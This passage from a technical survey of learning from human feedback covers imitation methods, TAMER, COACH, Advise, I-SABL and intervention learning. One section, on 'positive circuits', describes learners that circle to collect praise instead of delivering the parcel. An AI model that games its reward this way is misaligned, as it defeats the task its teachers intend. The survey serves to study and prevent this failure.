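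"Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning" suggests using DAgger to reach a reasonable policy and AggreVaTe only to refine it. AggreVaTe takes less effort in tasks such as parsing a sentence, where a program can often compute the expert's cost-to-go quickly without anyone finishing the run.

### A road that only the expert can drive

AggreVaTe measures an action's cost assuming the *expert* takes over afterwards, but the learner may be much less skilled. In Ross and Bagnell's example, a short, narrow road between two cliffs and a long, safe road lead to the same goal. The expert takes the narrow road. No policy available to the learner can stay on it, although some could drive the long one safely.

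Suppose the narrow road costs the expert 20 and the long road costs 50. The learner could also drive the long road at a cost of 50, but it would fall off the narrow one at a cost of 100. At the fork, AggreVaTe compares the expert's two costs and trains the learner to take the narrow road. The theorem still holds because x is large when no available policy can match the expert's low costs on that road, but with such a large x it guarantees nothing useful. Labels would not help, since DAgger's expert would also choose the narrow road.

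Ross and Bagnell's second algorithm, NRPI (No-Regret Policy Iteration), swaps the roles of the expert and the learner. It starts from states that the designer supplies, such as states from the expert's runs, tries an action, and lets the *learner* finish the run. The measured cost then depends on how the learner acts after that action, so the narrow road at the fork gets a cost of 100.

This helps only if the starting states resemble those a good policy would visit. The guarantee compares the learner with policies that visit states similar to the starting ones, and it multiplies any mismatch by a factor that generally grows with T². If all the starting states come from an expert who always takes the narrow road, the robot never practises on the long road.

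### Predicting the teacher's mark

Both algorithms need a measurable cost, and AggreVaTe also needs an expert who can finish the run. A teacher who only labels actions "good" or "bad" provides neither, so some methods use those labels as the reward or cost.

Knox and Stone describe an agent in a virtual kitchen, built by Thomaz and Breazeal, that used reward shaping, with the marks added to the task's own reward. Their own framework, TAMER, keeps the two signals apart and leaves out the task's reward altogether. It repeats a short loop at every time step:

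1. Read the teacher's mark since the last step.
2. If there is one, compare it with the predicted mark for the last state and action, and adjust the prediction.
3. Predict the mark for every action available now, and take the action with the highest prediction.

TAMER doesn't learn when the teacher gives no feedback, because the teacher may have looked away or may have been satisfied and gone. It also works without deliberate exploration in many tasks. For example, if the robot keeps going left at the junction, the teacher keeps marking it bad until the predicted feedback for going left drops below that for another exit. Knox and Stone warn that this fails when the teacher doesn't know about a good action or can't judge it. In two test tasks, people without special training used TAMER to teach a good policy in fewer episodes than ordinary reinforcement learning needed.

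TAMER is similar in structure to AggreVaTe with regression. Both learn to predict a number for each action in each state, then pick the action with the best predicted number. That number is a measured cost in AggreVaTe and a person's judgement in TAMER.

An ordinary reinforcement learner would value a series of marks h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on at

h₀ + γh₁ + γ²h₂ + …,

where γ is the discount factor. TAMER doesn't add up later marks, so in effect it sets γ to 0. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that all earlier systems for learning from human reward had also discounted unusually heavily. Some used a γ of 0.7 or 0.75, whereas learners with a programmed reward rarely use less than 0.9.

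When the discount factor γ is 0, learning from reward and learning from labels are nearly the same. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, prove this for simple learners with a separate entry for each state and action. A learner that stores the average mark for each entry is identical to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with γ = 0. They also describe a learner that multiplies an action's probability by a fixed factor after a "good" mark, divides it by that factor after a "bad" one, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If all actions start equally likely and the factor is 4, the result is the weighting that Advise uses at a consistency of 0.8, because 0.8/0.2 = 4. The two learners reach the same policy, even though Advise treats the marks as evidence about the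 best action and the other treats them as reward.

TAMER still differs from a label learner in how it treats the size of a mark. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this by using TAMER to train a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward.

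Praising an action can make a robot trained with TAMER abandon it, because TAMER learns to predict the number the teacher gives. Suppose it predicts 5 for staying and 3 for driving, and the teacher rewards staying with a 1. An update that closes 60% of the gap lowers the prediction for staying to 2.6, below the prediction for driving, so the robot drives instead. A label learner would treat the same 1 as "good" and become more likely to stay.

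### Marks that compare an action with current behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues interpret a mark as comparing an action with what the learner usually does, so even weak praise means the action was better than usual. Their algorithm, COACH, builds on *actor-critic* methods, in which a critic estimates how much better or worse a step went than expected, and the policy, or actor, changes accordingly. On average, the critic's estimate equals the advantage. COACH replaces the critic with the teacher's marks. If the marks are advantages, the policy converges to a local optimum of the expected return. The learner doesn't need to add up future marks, because the advantage already accounts for future rewards.

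This reading also fits the fact that teachers praise less over time. At the junction, going straight has an advantage of +3.5 at first. Once the robot goes straight 90% of the time and left otherwise, the junction has a value of 9.4 and the advantage of going straight falls to 0.6. When the robot always goes straight, the advantage is zero. The teacher can then stop giving marks, and the robot keeps what it has learned because COACH changes nothing without a mark.

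In the robot tests, COACH learned five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three that the trainer taught directly but neither of the two that combined simpler parts. For one of these, the trainer first taught the robot to follow a ball and then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used fading praise, which suits COACH, so the tests are weak evidence of how well ordinary teachers would do.

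Such marks could also solve the problem of the narrow road, because the advantage depends on what the learner would do afterwards, not on what the expert would do. If the learner takes each road half the time, its average cost at the fork is (100 + 50)/2 = 75, so the narrow road is 25 worse than average and the long road is 25 better. A teacher who knows that the robot would fall should therefore mark the narrow road as bad, even if the teacher could drive it easily.

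### When praise adds up to a circle

The main objection to treating marks as reward is that the robot may loop, collecting praise without finishing the task. Suppose, for example, that four squares of warehouse floor form a block, numbered 1 to 4, with the packing table next to square 4. The teacher gives +1 for each step from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to the table, and −1 for stepping from 4 back to 1. Each mark is a fair comment on its step.

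Going directly to the table earns 4 and ends the run. A lap of the four squares earns 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, and the robot can repeat it. Three laps followed by a delivery earn 10, and each further lap adds 2, so a robot that maximises the undiscounted sum never delivers.

Discounting changes the comparison. At square 4, delivering is worth 1. Going back earns −1 at once, then γ + γ² + γ³ on the way round, and the pattern repeats every four steps. Circling for ever is therefore worth

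(γ + γ² + γ³ − 1) / (1 − γ⁴).

| Discount factor γ | Value of circling from square 4 | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as in TAMER) | −1.00 | delivers |
| 0.5 | −0.13 | delivers |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | delivers |
| 0.75 | 1.07 | circles |
| 0.9 | 4.18 | circles |
| 0.99 | 49.2 | circles |

To stop the circling at γ = 0.99, the teacher would have to give the delivery a mark of about 50. Without discounting, no finite mark for the delivery would be enough, and the teacher would have to give the step back a mark of −3 or lower. A learner that treats the marks as labels delivers in every case, because "back to square 1" is labelled bad and "to the table" is labelled good.

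In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone called this the "positive circuits" problem and traced it to teachers' general bias towards positive marks. The problem explains why heavy discounting had worked so well in earlier systems.

With heavy discounting, however, the learner can't work out a route from a mark on the goal alone. In their 2014 paper, Knox and Stone instead let the task continue after the goal, so that later marks still count. If the robot returns to square 1 after each delivery, then every four steps delivering earns +4 and circling earns +2, so the same marks now favour delivery. In their user studies, this change reduced the problem and sometimes removed it, and it allowed the first successful learning from human reward with little discounting. The problem came back when the learner updated its estimates mostly for states near its current position, as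 a learner in a large task might have to.

Marks that were exact advantages would not create such loops. If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, an action's advantage is its task reward, plus the value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. As long as the robot's policy stays the same, the values cancel around a loop and only the task rewards remain. For a robot circling on an empty floor, these are small penalties for lost time. So teachers whose marks have a positive total around a loop are not giving exact advantages either.

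### Whether people mean praise as reward

Mark Ho and colleagues used such loops to find out what teachers intend. A teacher who expects the learner to maximise praise should avoid giving net positive feedback over a loop, or remove it once the learner starts to circle, whereas a teacher who uses praise to comment on actions has no reason to worry about loops.

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reported the first two experiments. Participants trained virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles to follow a path from the bottom left corner to a house at the top right without entering the garden. Participants responded to each move on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding halfway to −1 and praise halfway to +1.

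In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 different dogs make one move apiece, which covered every possible move. The researchers added up each person's marks along a six-step loop that followed the path almost to the house and returned through the garden. The average total was +1.20, and 36 of the 39 totals were positive. Only one participant gave marks that would suit a reward-maximising learner. About nine in ten said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to no response at all, so the participants didn't think dogs ignore later treats.

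A longer paper by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), reanalysed the same data and added further experiments. One tested whether the result came from mixing words with physical rewards. It gave 40 people a scale of shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and another 40 a scale of only scolding and praise. In the first group 36 people created at least one profitable loop, and in the second 35 did, so people apparently used even physical rewards as comments.

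The reanalysis supports labels less than the paper's title suggests. Of the 39 original participants, 15 gave roughly the marks a label learner needs, rewarding correct steps and punishing incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house. They seem to have been judging where the dog was rather than what it had just done. A label learner would learn from their marks that moving away from the house along the path is also correct.

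Teachers praise less as the learner improves. In one experiment, 37 people trained a single dog whose steady improvement was programmed in advance. On the last day, when the dog walked the loop, their marks still added up to +0.67 on average. With 41 other participants and seven days of perfect behaviour before the loop, the average was only +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. Correct steps on the path still received about +0.4 that day. This decline fits the advantage reading, although MacGlashan and colleagues point out that tired teachers would also give less feedback.

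The participants also judged the dog's ability well. Their daily ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with the true probability that the dog would act as taught. This gives some support to the advantage reading, which requires teachers to know what the learner currently does.

The most direct test let people teach real learning algorithms. In each of three versions, 180 participants trained either one of four reward-maximising learners or one of two that treated marks as evidence about the correct action. Participants had ten rounds of up to ten steps each. They taught all the learners to stay on the path about equally well, except in the version without random exploration, where the reward-maximisers did worse. The reward-maximisers had much more trouble reaching the house, and tended to collect praise by going back and forth along the path. Algorithms that were better at maximising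 reward were generally harder to teach.

The participants could see this happening but didn't reduce their praise for the intermediate steps. In the first version, they even gave slightly more praise to the learners that could plan ahead and so exploit it best. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual child instead of a dog.

The reward-maximisers could be taught. In simulations, an artificial teacher succeeded with all six learners by giving a large reward for entering the house and moderate punishments for stepping back or into the garden. Chuang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a dog on a row of four tiles. They calculated that an ideal teacher would need about 11 steps on average, whatever the learner's discount factor. But people taught efficiently only when the discount factor was low and the learning rate high. Showing participants how each possible mark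 would change the learner's estimates improved their teaching only a little.

All of these tasks were tiny, and nobody told the teachers how the learner worked, so professional trainers with good instructions might do better. But the results give designers little reason to hope that ordinary users will adapt to a reward-maximising learner. People who receive punishment also seem to look for its meaning. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates a message to work as well as a harmful one.

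### Stakes and scale

A defender of labels has to accept the dock example. But reward has a size, and the sizes of human marks are not reliable enough for the marks to be read as reward.

In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 79% of the answers lay almost exactly on one of the scale's five labelled points, although participants could choose any value in between. The points also didn't add up the way their numbers do. On the scale, a shock and a biscuit sum to zero, and participants split 16 to 16 over whether a dog would prefer the pair to nothing. Two scoldings and a biscuit also sum to zero, yet 25 of 39 participants thought the dog would prefer them to nothing.

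A scale with a fixed lower limit can't represent the dock example. The fall is 200 times as bad as a swerve, but a teacher who gives a swerve −0.5 can go no lower than −1 for the fall. Suppose the teacher marks each action and finds nothing wrong with "straight ahead" once the robot is lying in the yard. The policy that swerves ten times then gets −5 and the policy that drives off the edge gets −1, so adding up the teacher's marks favours the fall, just as counting errors does.

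Ross and Bagnell's argument therefore supports measured costs, and it doesn't apply to a person pressing buttons. Their remark about crude estimates suggests an easier solution: the teacher keeps giving labels and adds a rough weight in the few places where a mistake would be serious. In the aisle and dock edge example, the cost of a wrong turn is 45 times as high at the edge as in the aisle. Training on weighted labels produces the safe action once the weight on the edge exceeds 9, so the teacher's estimate could be too low by a factor of almost five and still prevent the fall.

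## Partial labels and the meaning of an unmarked action

Extra weight on a label helps only where there is a label, and most of a robot's actions never get one. A teacher may mark one action in a state and leave the others unmarked. The teacher may give no mark at all in a state, perhaps because nobody was watching. And a "bad" mark leaves open which action would have been good. (A label can even cover only part of an action, as when Li and colleagues' teacher corrected one of two arms.)

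If the robot goes left and the teacher watches without comment, the silence may carry information about going left, but it carries none about going right, which the robot didn't try. The user model of Judah and colleagues uses the same δ whether or not the robot took the unmarked action.

### How much information a mark contains

Information is measured in bits, and one bit halves the number of equally likely candidates. Suppose exactly one of the four exits at the junction is right and the robot has no idea which. Naming the right exit cuts four candidates to one, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A correct "good" mark also gives 2 bits, but the robot can receive one only if it picked the right exit. A correct "bad" mark leaves three candidates and gives log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. A robot that picks at random gets "good" a quarter of the time, so a mark gives about 0.81 bits on average.

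Later "bad" marks give more information because fewer candidates remain. The second gives 0.58 bits and the third gives 1, so three "bad" marks give 2 bits in total, the same as naming the exit. The gap grows quickly with more actions. The table's values apply when the marks are correct and the robot tries the actions in random order without repeating any.

| Actions | Bits from naming the right one | Bits from the first "bad" mark | "Bad" marks needed, average | "Bad" marks needed, worst case |
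|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.42 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 64 | 6.0 | 0.023 | 31.5 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.0014 | 499.5 | 999 |

As the number of actions increases, the information in a named action grows logarithmically, while the number of "bad" marks needed to identify that action grows linearly.

The problem is worse with continuous actions. Strictly, marking a steering command of 0.31 "bad" rules out only that value and leaves infinitely many others. The mark is useful only if the learner assumes that similar commands are also bad. If each mark covers a twentieth of the steering range, the robot has 20 candidates for steering alone, but 8,000 if it must also choose a speed and an arm position at the same precision. A correction of "more" or "less" is much more informative here than "bad". If the robot steers at the midpoint of the remaining range each time,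 each correction halves that range, and five are enough to pick out one of the 20 candidates.

Two marks can give the same number of bits but differ in usefulness. If two of the four exits are right, there are six possible pairs, and marking one exit "good" or "bad" leaves three, so either mark gives exactly 1 bit. The "good" mark is more useful because it gives the robot an exit it can keep using, whereas after a "bad" mark it still has to search.

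### Three readings of silence

The simplest reading of a teacher's silence is that it contains no information. Griffith and colleagues built Advise on this assumption, and TAMER also learns nothing when the teacher is silent. Silence could instead mean mild approval, since people often speak up only when something goes wrong, or mild disapproval, as when a dog trainer withholds a treat.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, treat all three as special cases of one model. Advise has a single feedback likelihood, L. Their model has two: L₊ is the probability of a mark after an action that the teacher judges right, and L₋ is the same for an action judged wrong. The teacher's judgement is itself correct with probability C. The probability of silence is then

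C(1 − L₊) + (1 − C)(1 − L₋) after a right action, and

(1 − C)(1 − L₊) + C(1 − L₋) after a wrong one.

Only the ratio of the two matters. Suppose exactly one of the four exits is correct, all four are equally likely at first, C = 0.95, and the robot goes left. The teacher's silence changes the probability that left is correct as follows.

| Teacher's habit | L₊ | L₋ | Ratio | Probability that left is right |
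|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks nearly everything | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Comments somewhat more on mistakes | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.38 |
| Comments somewhat more on successes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Mostly punishes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.67 |
| Mostly praises | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

An explicit "good" would raise the probability to 0.86 and an explicit "bad" lower it to 0.02, regardless of the teacher's habit. When a teacher mostly praises, silence is therefore nearly as informative as an explicit "bad".

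The model assumes the teacher is watching. If the teacher has left the room, silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions, and a learner that keeps treating it as evidence will become confident without any basis.

### Inferring how a teacher uses silence

Loftin and colleagues built two learners on this model. SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) needs to know L₊ and L₋ in advance. I-SABL infers them. Where explicit marks have already shown which action is right, it can compare how often silence follows right and wrong actions, and then use the answer in states with few marks. It alternates between estimating the teacher's habit from its current guess at the policy and choosing, in each state, the action with the highest value of

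α × ("good" marks − "bad" marks) + β × silences.

The weight α is positive. The weight β is positive for a teacher who mostly punishes, negative for one who mostly praises, and near zero for one who marks good and bad actions equally often.

To find out what people do, Loftin and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to chase away rats. A rat appeared at one of 12 points around the screen, and the dog ran towards one of the four edges. Participants could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The dog's choice had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so each decision was a separate problem.

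In two studies with volunteers, participants were reward-focused in 125 of 227 training sessions, meaning that they marked more than half of the right actions and less than half of the wrong ones. Another 93 sessions were balanced, with more than half of each kind marked, and only 6 were punishment-focused. But some of the volunteers came from dog-training communities, where reward-only training is popular. Among paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, about 86% of sessions were balanced and 11% reward-focused, and showing the learner as a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow made no reliable difference. A designer therefore can't assume that silence means the same thing for all users.

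The first volunteer study compared SABL with two learners that averaged the marks as rewards of +1 and −1. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two. This result is evidence for treating marks as labels but not for using silence, because SABL assumed a balanced teacher and so ignored silence.

The second study tested the use of silence directly. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two performed about equally well until three quarters of the policy was correct, as expected if I-SABL first needs explicit marks to infer the teacher's habit. Participants began with a reward-focused strategy in three quarters of the sessions, which gave I-SABL an unusually large advantage.

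A learner that makes a wrong assumption about a teacher's silence can do worse than one that makes no assumption about it. In a simulated 15 × 15 grid, the learner had to identify which of 192 possible policies an artificial teacher was teaching. The table shows the average number of steps this took.

| Artificial teacher | Strategy inferred (I-SABL) | Silence ignored | Strategy known | Opposite strategy assumed |
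|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks both kinds | 44 | 47 | 47 | n/a |
| Mostly praises | 69 | 153 | 65 | usually failed |
| Mostly punishes | 76 | 191 | 51 | usually failed |

I-SABL needed 15 explicit marks from the punishing teacher, compared with 54 from the praising one. As the learner improved, the punishing teacher had fewer errors to mark, and the learner correctly interpreted the silence as approval.

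I-SABL assumes that a teacher's strategy never changes. In the first volunteer study, participants switched strategy during 15% of sessions, most often from mostly praising correct actions to also punishing mistakes. One participant described ignoring mistakes early on and punishing them once the dog had "learned" the task. Such a teacher's silence is a normal response to a mistake at first, but later it suggests that the action was correct. A learner that pools the silences from both periods will misinterpret them in each.

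### Silence from 26 human teachers

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tested whether instructions can determine what people mean when they leave an action unmarked. Their 26 participants watched videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". They left about 30% of the actions unmarked.

All participants first judged two videos without any instruction about silence. The researchers then told half the participants that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups judged the same two videos again, mirrored so that they looked new. An Advise learner with C set to 0.7 then played 1,000 games using each person's marks. The scores below are averages over those games. Because the learner eventually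 mastered both boards even without a teacher, the scores measure how quickly the marks helped.

| Source of marks | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated expert | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People could approve of several good moves, and they did better than the simulated expert. The simulated expert used one winning policy and marked every departure from it as bad, including moves that would also have won.

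Telling people that leaving an action unmarked meant "good" made their marks less useful. They were also told to press "correct" only when sure that an action was the best one. This discouraged positive marks, which are more informative than negative ones when few actions are right. The special instructions always came second, so boredom might have lowered the scores, but it can't alone explain why only one group's scores fell.

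Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the learner interpreted silence. Treating it as "good" worked best, even with marks from people who had been told that it meant "bad". The quality of play in the videos may explain this result, whether or not people mean silence as approval. The videos showed the researchers themselves playing, so the actions were much better than random. When Cederborg and colleagues replaced the human marks with "good" for every action in the videos, the learner did significantly better than with "bad" for every action. Treating silence as approval therefore turned the unmarked actions into demonstrations by a fairly competent player. A beginner robot's unmarked actions would not be competent demonstrations.

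### When the teacher doesn't take over

Silence means something more definite when the teacher can grab the controls. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions* (2020), assume that a teacher who leaves the robot alone considers its behaviour good enough, though not necessarily the best. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), learns a score Q(s, a) for each action in each state, where lower is better, and the robot takes the action with the lowest score. Each run with a takeover produces three kinds of constraint:

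- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the robot's actions well before the takeover, where B is a fixed threshold.
- Q(s, a) > B for the robot's last actions before the takeover, 15 steps in the experiments.
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for each action a of the teacher and every alternative a′.

Suppose the warehouse robot drives for 50 steps and the teacher then steers for 10. HG-DAgger learns only from what the teacher does during takeovers, so it gets 10 labels. EIL gets those 10 plus 35 steps of approval and 15 of disapproval.

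The approval is deliberately weak. If B is 0 and the robot's action scores −0.3, the first constraint holds even if the robot would now prefer another action that scores −2. Unlike a label in behaviour cloning, this constraint doesn't penalise the alternatives, so it suits tasks with several acceptable actions.

To train the score, EIL replaces each constraint with a penalty proportional to the violation, such as max(0, Q(s, a) − B) for the first. It adds up the penalties over all data so far, as DAgger does with its labels. As printed, the penalties are zero for a function that scores every action at exactly B, even though such a function doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones. Requiring each constraint to hold by some margin would fix this.

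These constraints are meant to fill a gap in learning from takeovers alone. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the paper, gives an example in which one turn leads to a bad place and the teacher always steers the learner out. A learner trained only on takeovers can copy the rescue perfectly and still take the bad turn every time, because none of its labels concern that turn. EIL adds a label that marks the turn as bad.

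The experiments partly support the method. In a driving simulator, EIL needed fewer expert actions and fewer total steps than HG-DAgger, DAgger or behaviour cloning. On a real car at one-tenth scale, EIL needed 311 expert actions and 1,120 total steps to learn a right turn without collisions, while HG-DAgger needed only 223 and 560. Spencer and colleagues nevertheless present the real-car results as confirming the simulation. EIL's final policy was smoother than HG-DAgger's, with a jerkiness of 0.0135 against 0.0217. They attribute this to the approved stretches of calm driving, since a teacher's rescues are mostly abrupt.

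This depends on an alert teacher. Suppose the robot starts to drift at step 40 and a distracted teacher takes over only at step 70. EIL marks steps 55 to 69 as bad and everything before them as good enough, so the first 15 steps of the drift count as approved. If the teacher never notices, the whole drift counts as approved. If a nervous teacher takes over while the robot is doing well, EIL marks good steps as bad. Spencer and colleagues chose the 15-step window to match how far ahead the car's controller planned, which was usually much longer than the teacher's reaction time. A longer window would catch more of the drift when the teacher is slow, but it would also mark more good driving as bad.

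In simulation, the learner had too little to learn from when the teacher intervened very rarely, and constant intervention kept it from reaching varied states. In a racing game with a simulated expert that judged similar situations inconsistently, Spencer and colleagues found that EIL learned quickly at first and then stopped improving, as did HG-DAgger.

### What a late reward can replace

A programmed reward doesn't depend on anyone's attention, so it covers every action the robot takes, marked or not. For actions the robot never tries, it gives no more information than silence does. It may also arrive late. If the robot is rewarded only for delivering a parcel, it must work out which of a hundred earlier actions led to the delivery.

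*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) calculates how much this delay can increase the number of runs needed to tell two versions of a process apart. The versions differ at only one step, which is sound in one and faulty in the other. The analysis covers supervisors who check every step, every k steps, or only the final result.

Let D be a measure of how different the two versions are right after that step (the chi-squared divergence between their states). Let r be the largest share of this difference that can survive each further step. After g more steps, at most D × r^g is left. If the two possible errors, a false alarm and a missed fault, may have a combined probability of at most 0.1, the number of runs must be at least

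0.81 / (D × r^g).

The table below gives the results for a process of 100 steps with r = 0.9 and D = 0.1. The last column is the most that the step can change the probability of passing the next check, and it follows from the same bound.

| Checks | Longest wait for a check | Runs needed, at least | Largest effect on passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 steps | 10 | 24 | 9.3 points |
| Every 25 steps | 25 | 113 | 4.2 points |
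| Every 50 steps | 50 | 1,572 | 1.1 points |
| Only at the end | 100 | about 305,000 | 0.08 points |

A check at every step would need about 9 runs. If all steps lose information at the same rate, evenly spaced checks are best for the worst-placed step. More runs are a poor substitute for more checks, since at r = 0.9 doubling the runs extends the reach by only about 6.6 steps. Repeating runs from the same starting point helps even less if their results are correlated. At a correlation of 0.2, any number of repeats gives at most as much information as five independent runs.

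These numbers depend on strong assumptions. The next state must depend only on the current one, all runs must come from one fixed policy, and the two versions must be identical apart from the single step. A check must also report on the state of the process, so that it can reveal earlier faults, but a critique may concern only the latest action. Most importantly, every step must blur the effects of earlier ones, with r below 1. After a fall off the loading dock, the parcel stays undelivered whatever happens next, so r is close to 1 and the final result alone is enough to identify the mistake fairly quickly.

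The bound also covers only tests that use the results of the checks, although the learner in Emadi's model can see every state. Suppose the robot stays in its lane with probability 0.9 at each step and delivers only if it ends in lane A. After 20 steps, starting in A instead of B raises the chance of delivery by just 1.2 percentage points, so detecting the difference would take thousands of final results. But a learner that records the lanes soon sees that the robot tends to stay in its lane, and can infer that A is the better start. Reinforcement learning methods that estimate a state's value from the states that follow it use this kind of information. Emadi cites a 2025 result by Jia and colleagues that final results and step labels differ only moderately in the number of samples they require if the data cover the relevant states well enough. In Emadi's setting, however, coverage gets exponentially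 worse as the process gets longer.

The harm is smaller still because, as the last column of the table shows, a step whose quality is almost impossible to judge from the final result also has almost no effect on that result. A robot that only has to deliver parcels can get such a step wrong with little effect on its success rate, although faults at all of the first 50 steps could together lower that rate by up to about 20 points. In a mathematical proof, however, a wrong step matters even if the final answer happens to be right, so a label on the step itself is much harder to replace.

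## Inconsistent labels and mistaken teachers

When a label is missing, the robot has to learn on its own, but a wrong label can teach it the wrong action. Teachers give wrong or conflicting labels for several reasons, and averaging over more labels helps with only one of them.

Random slips, such as pressing the wrong button, are independent of one another. If a teacher means to mark "left" as bad but slips one time in five, a single mark is right 80% of the time. The majority of three marks is right 90% of the time, and the majority of nine is right 98% of the time.

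A steady bias produces the same mistake every time. A teacher who wrongly believes that the right-hand aisle is blocked will mark every right turn at the junction "bad", and a hundred such marks contain no more information than one. Cederborg and colleagues point out that a person who has misjudged an action in some state may be more likely to misjudge it there again.

Teachers can also change their minds. Suppose the teacher praises the left-hand detour ten times while a forklift is working in the main aisle, then wants the robot to go straight once the forklift has left. The old marks were right when the teacher gave them, but they outweigh the next nine marks for going straight. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people judge an action partly by how the learner has been behaving, so marks can shift even if the teacher's view of the task stays the same.

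Teachers can also disagree with each other, even if each is consistent. One may want the fastest route, while another wants the robot to keep away from pedestrians. Averaging their marks favors whoever gives more of them, or neither teacher if the marks cancel out.

### How Advise weighs a mark

Advise, the method of Griffith and colleagues, is designed for random slips. Suppose an action has r "right" marks and w "wrong" ones from a teacher with consistency C. The marks then have a probability proportional to C^r (1 − C)^w if the action is optimal and (1 − C)^r C^w if it isn't. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the action is optimal:

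C^r (1 − C)^w / (C^r (1 − C)^w + (1 − C)^r C^w).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by C^w (1 − C)^w gives C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), where Δ = r − w.

This formula looks at each action separately. If each state has only one optimal action, as Advise assumes, evidence for one exit is also evidence against the others. The weight of action a is then

C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions).

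Multiplying these weights into the policy learned from reward correctly combines the two sources of evidence if they are independent given the true answer. With C = 0.8 and one "bad" mark on left, the calculation at the junction is as follows.

| | Left | Straight | Right | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learned from reward | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Weight from the mark | 1.25 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
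| Product | 0.625 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| New policy | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

Strong evidence from reward can outweigh a mark. If the robot had learned from reward to go left with probability 0.99, one "bad" mark would lower that to only 0.96.

Assuming a single optimal action distorts the weights at this junction, where going straight and turning right are equally good. Suppose going straight has ten "correct" marks and turning right has eight, simply because the robot went straight more often. Each extra mark multiplies the weight by C/(1 − C), which is 4 here, so going straight gets 16 times the weight of turning right. The formula for separate actions, which Cederborg and colleagues used with their human teachers, gives each action a probability above 0.999.

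Both versions fail when a teacher has a steady bias. If a teacher always misjudges the same fifth of all actions, C is still 0.8. After five "right" marks on one action, the formula gives a probability of 0.999 that the action is optimal, but the true probability is still about 0.8 because the last four marks only repeat the first.

### Advise compared with three other methods

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods that convert each mark into a number:

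- *Reward shaping* adds the number to the task's reward.
- *Action biasing* leaves the reward alone and adds the number to the action's score when the agent chooses.
- *Control sharing* sometimes takes the action with the best feedback and otherwise follows the policy learned from reward.

All three use an "influence" setting that rises with each mark and decays between marks. The tests used Pac-Man on a 5 × 5 grid and Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road, on a 4 × 4 grid. Each win added 500 points and each loss subtracted 500. The scores show the total reward over 300 episodes relative to the same learner without a teacher, as a fraction of the maximum possible. A score of zero means the marks made no difference.

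| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (L = 1, C = 1) | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Printed as L = 0.1, C = 1 | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Printed as L = 1, C = 0.55 | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
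| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Advise was clearly best with perfect feedback. With moderate feedback it won in Frogger, but action biasing won in Pac-Man.

The other two conditions are hard to interpret because their headings in the paper don't match their parameter values. "Reduced consistency" stands above L = 0.1 and C = 1, and "reduced frequency" above L = 1 and C = 0.55, so either the headings or the values are swapped. It is more likely the values, because the paper attributes control sharing's score of −2.87 to reduced consistency, and an Advise learner set to treat its marks as nearly random should score close to zero. If so, nearly random marks did not harm Advise but pushed all three other methods below the baseline in Pac-Man, and rare but correct marks helped Advise a little.

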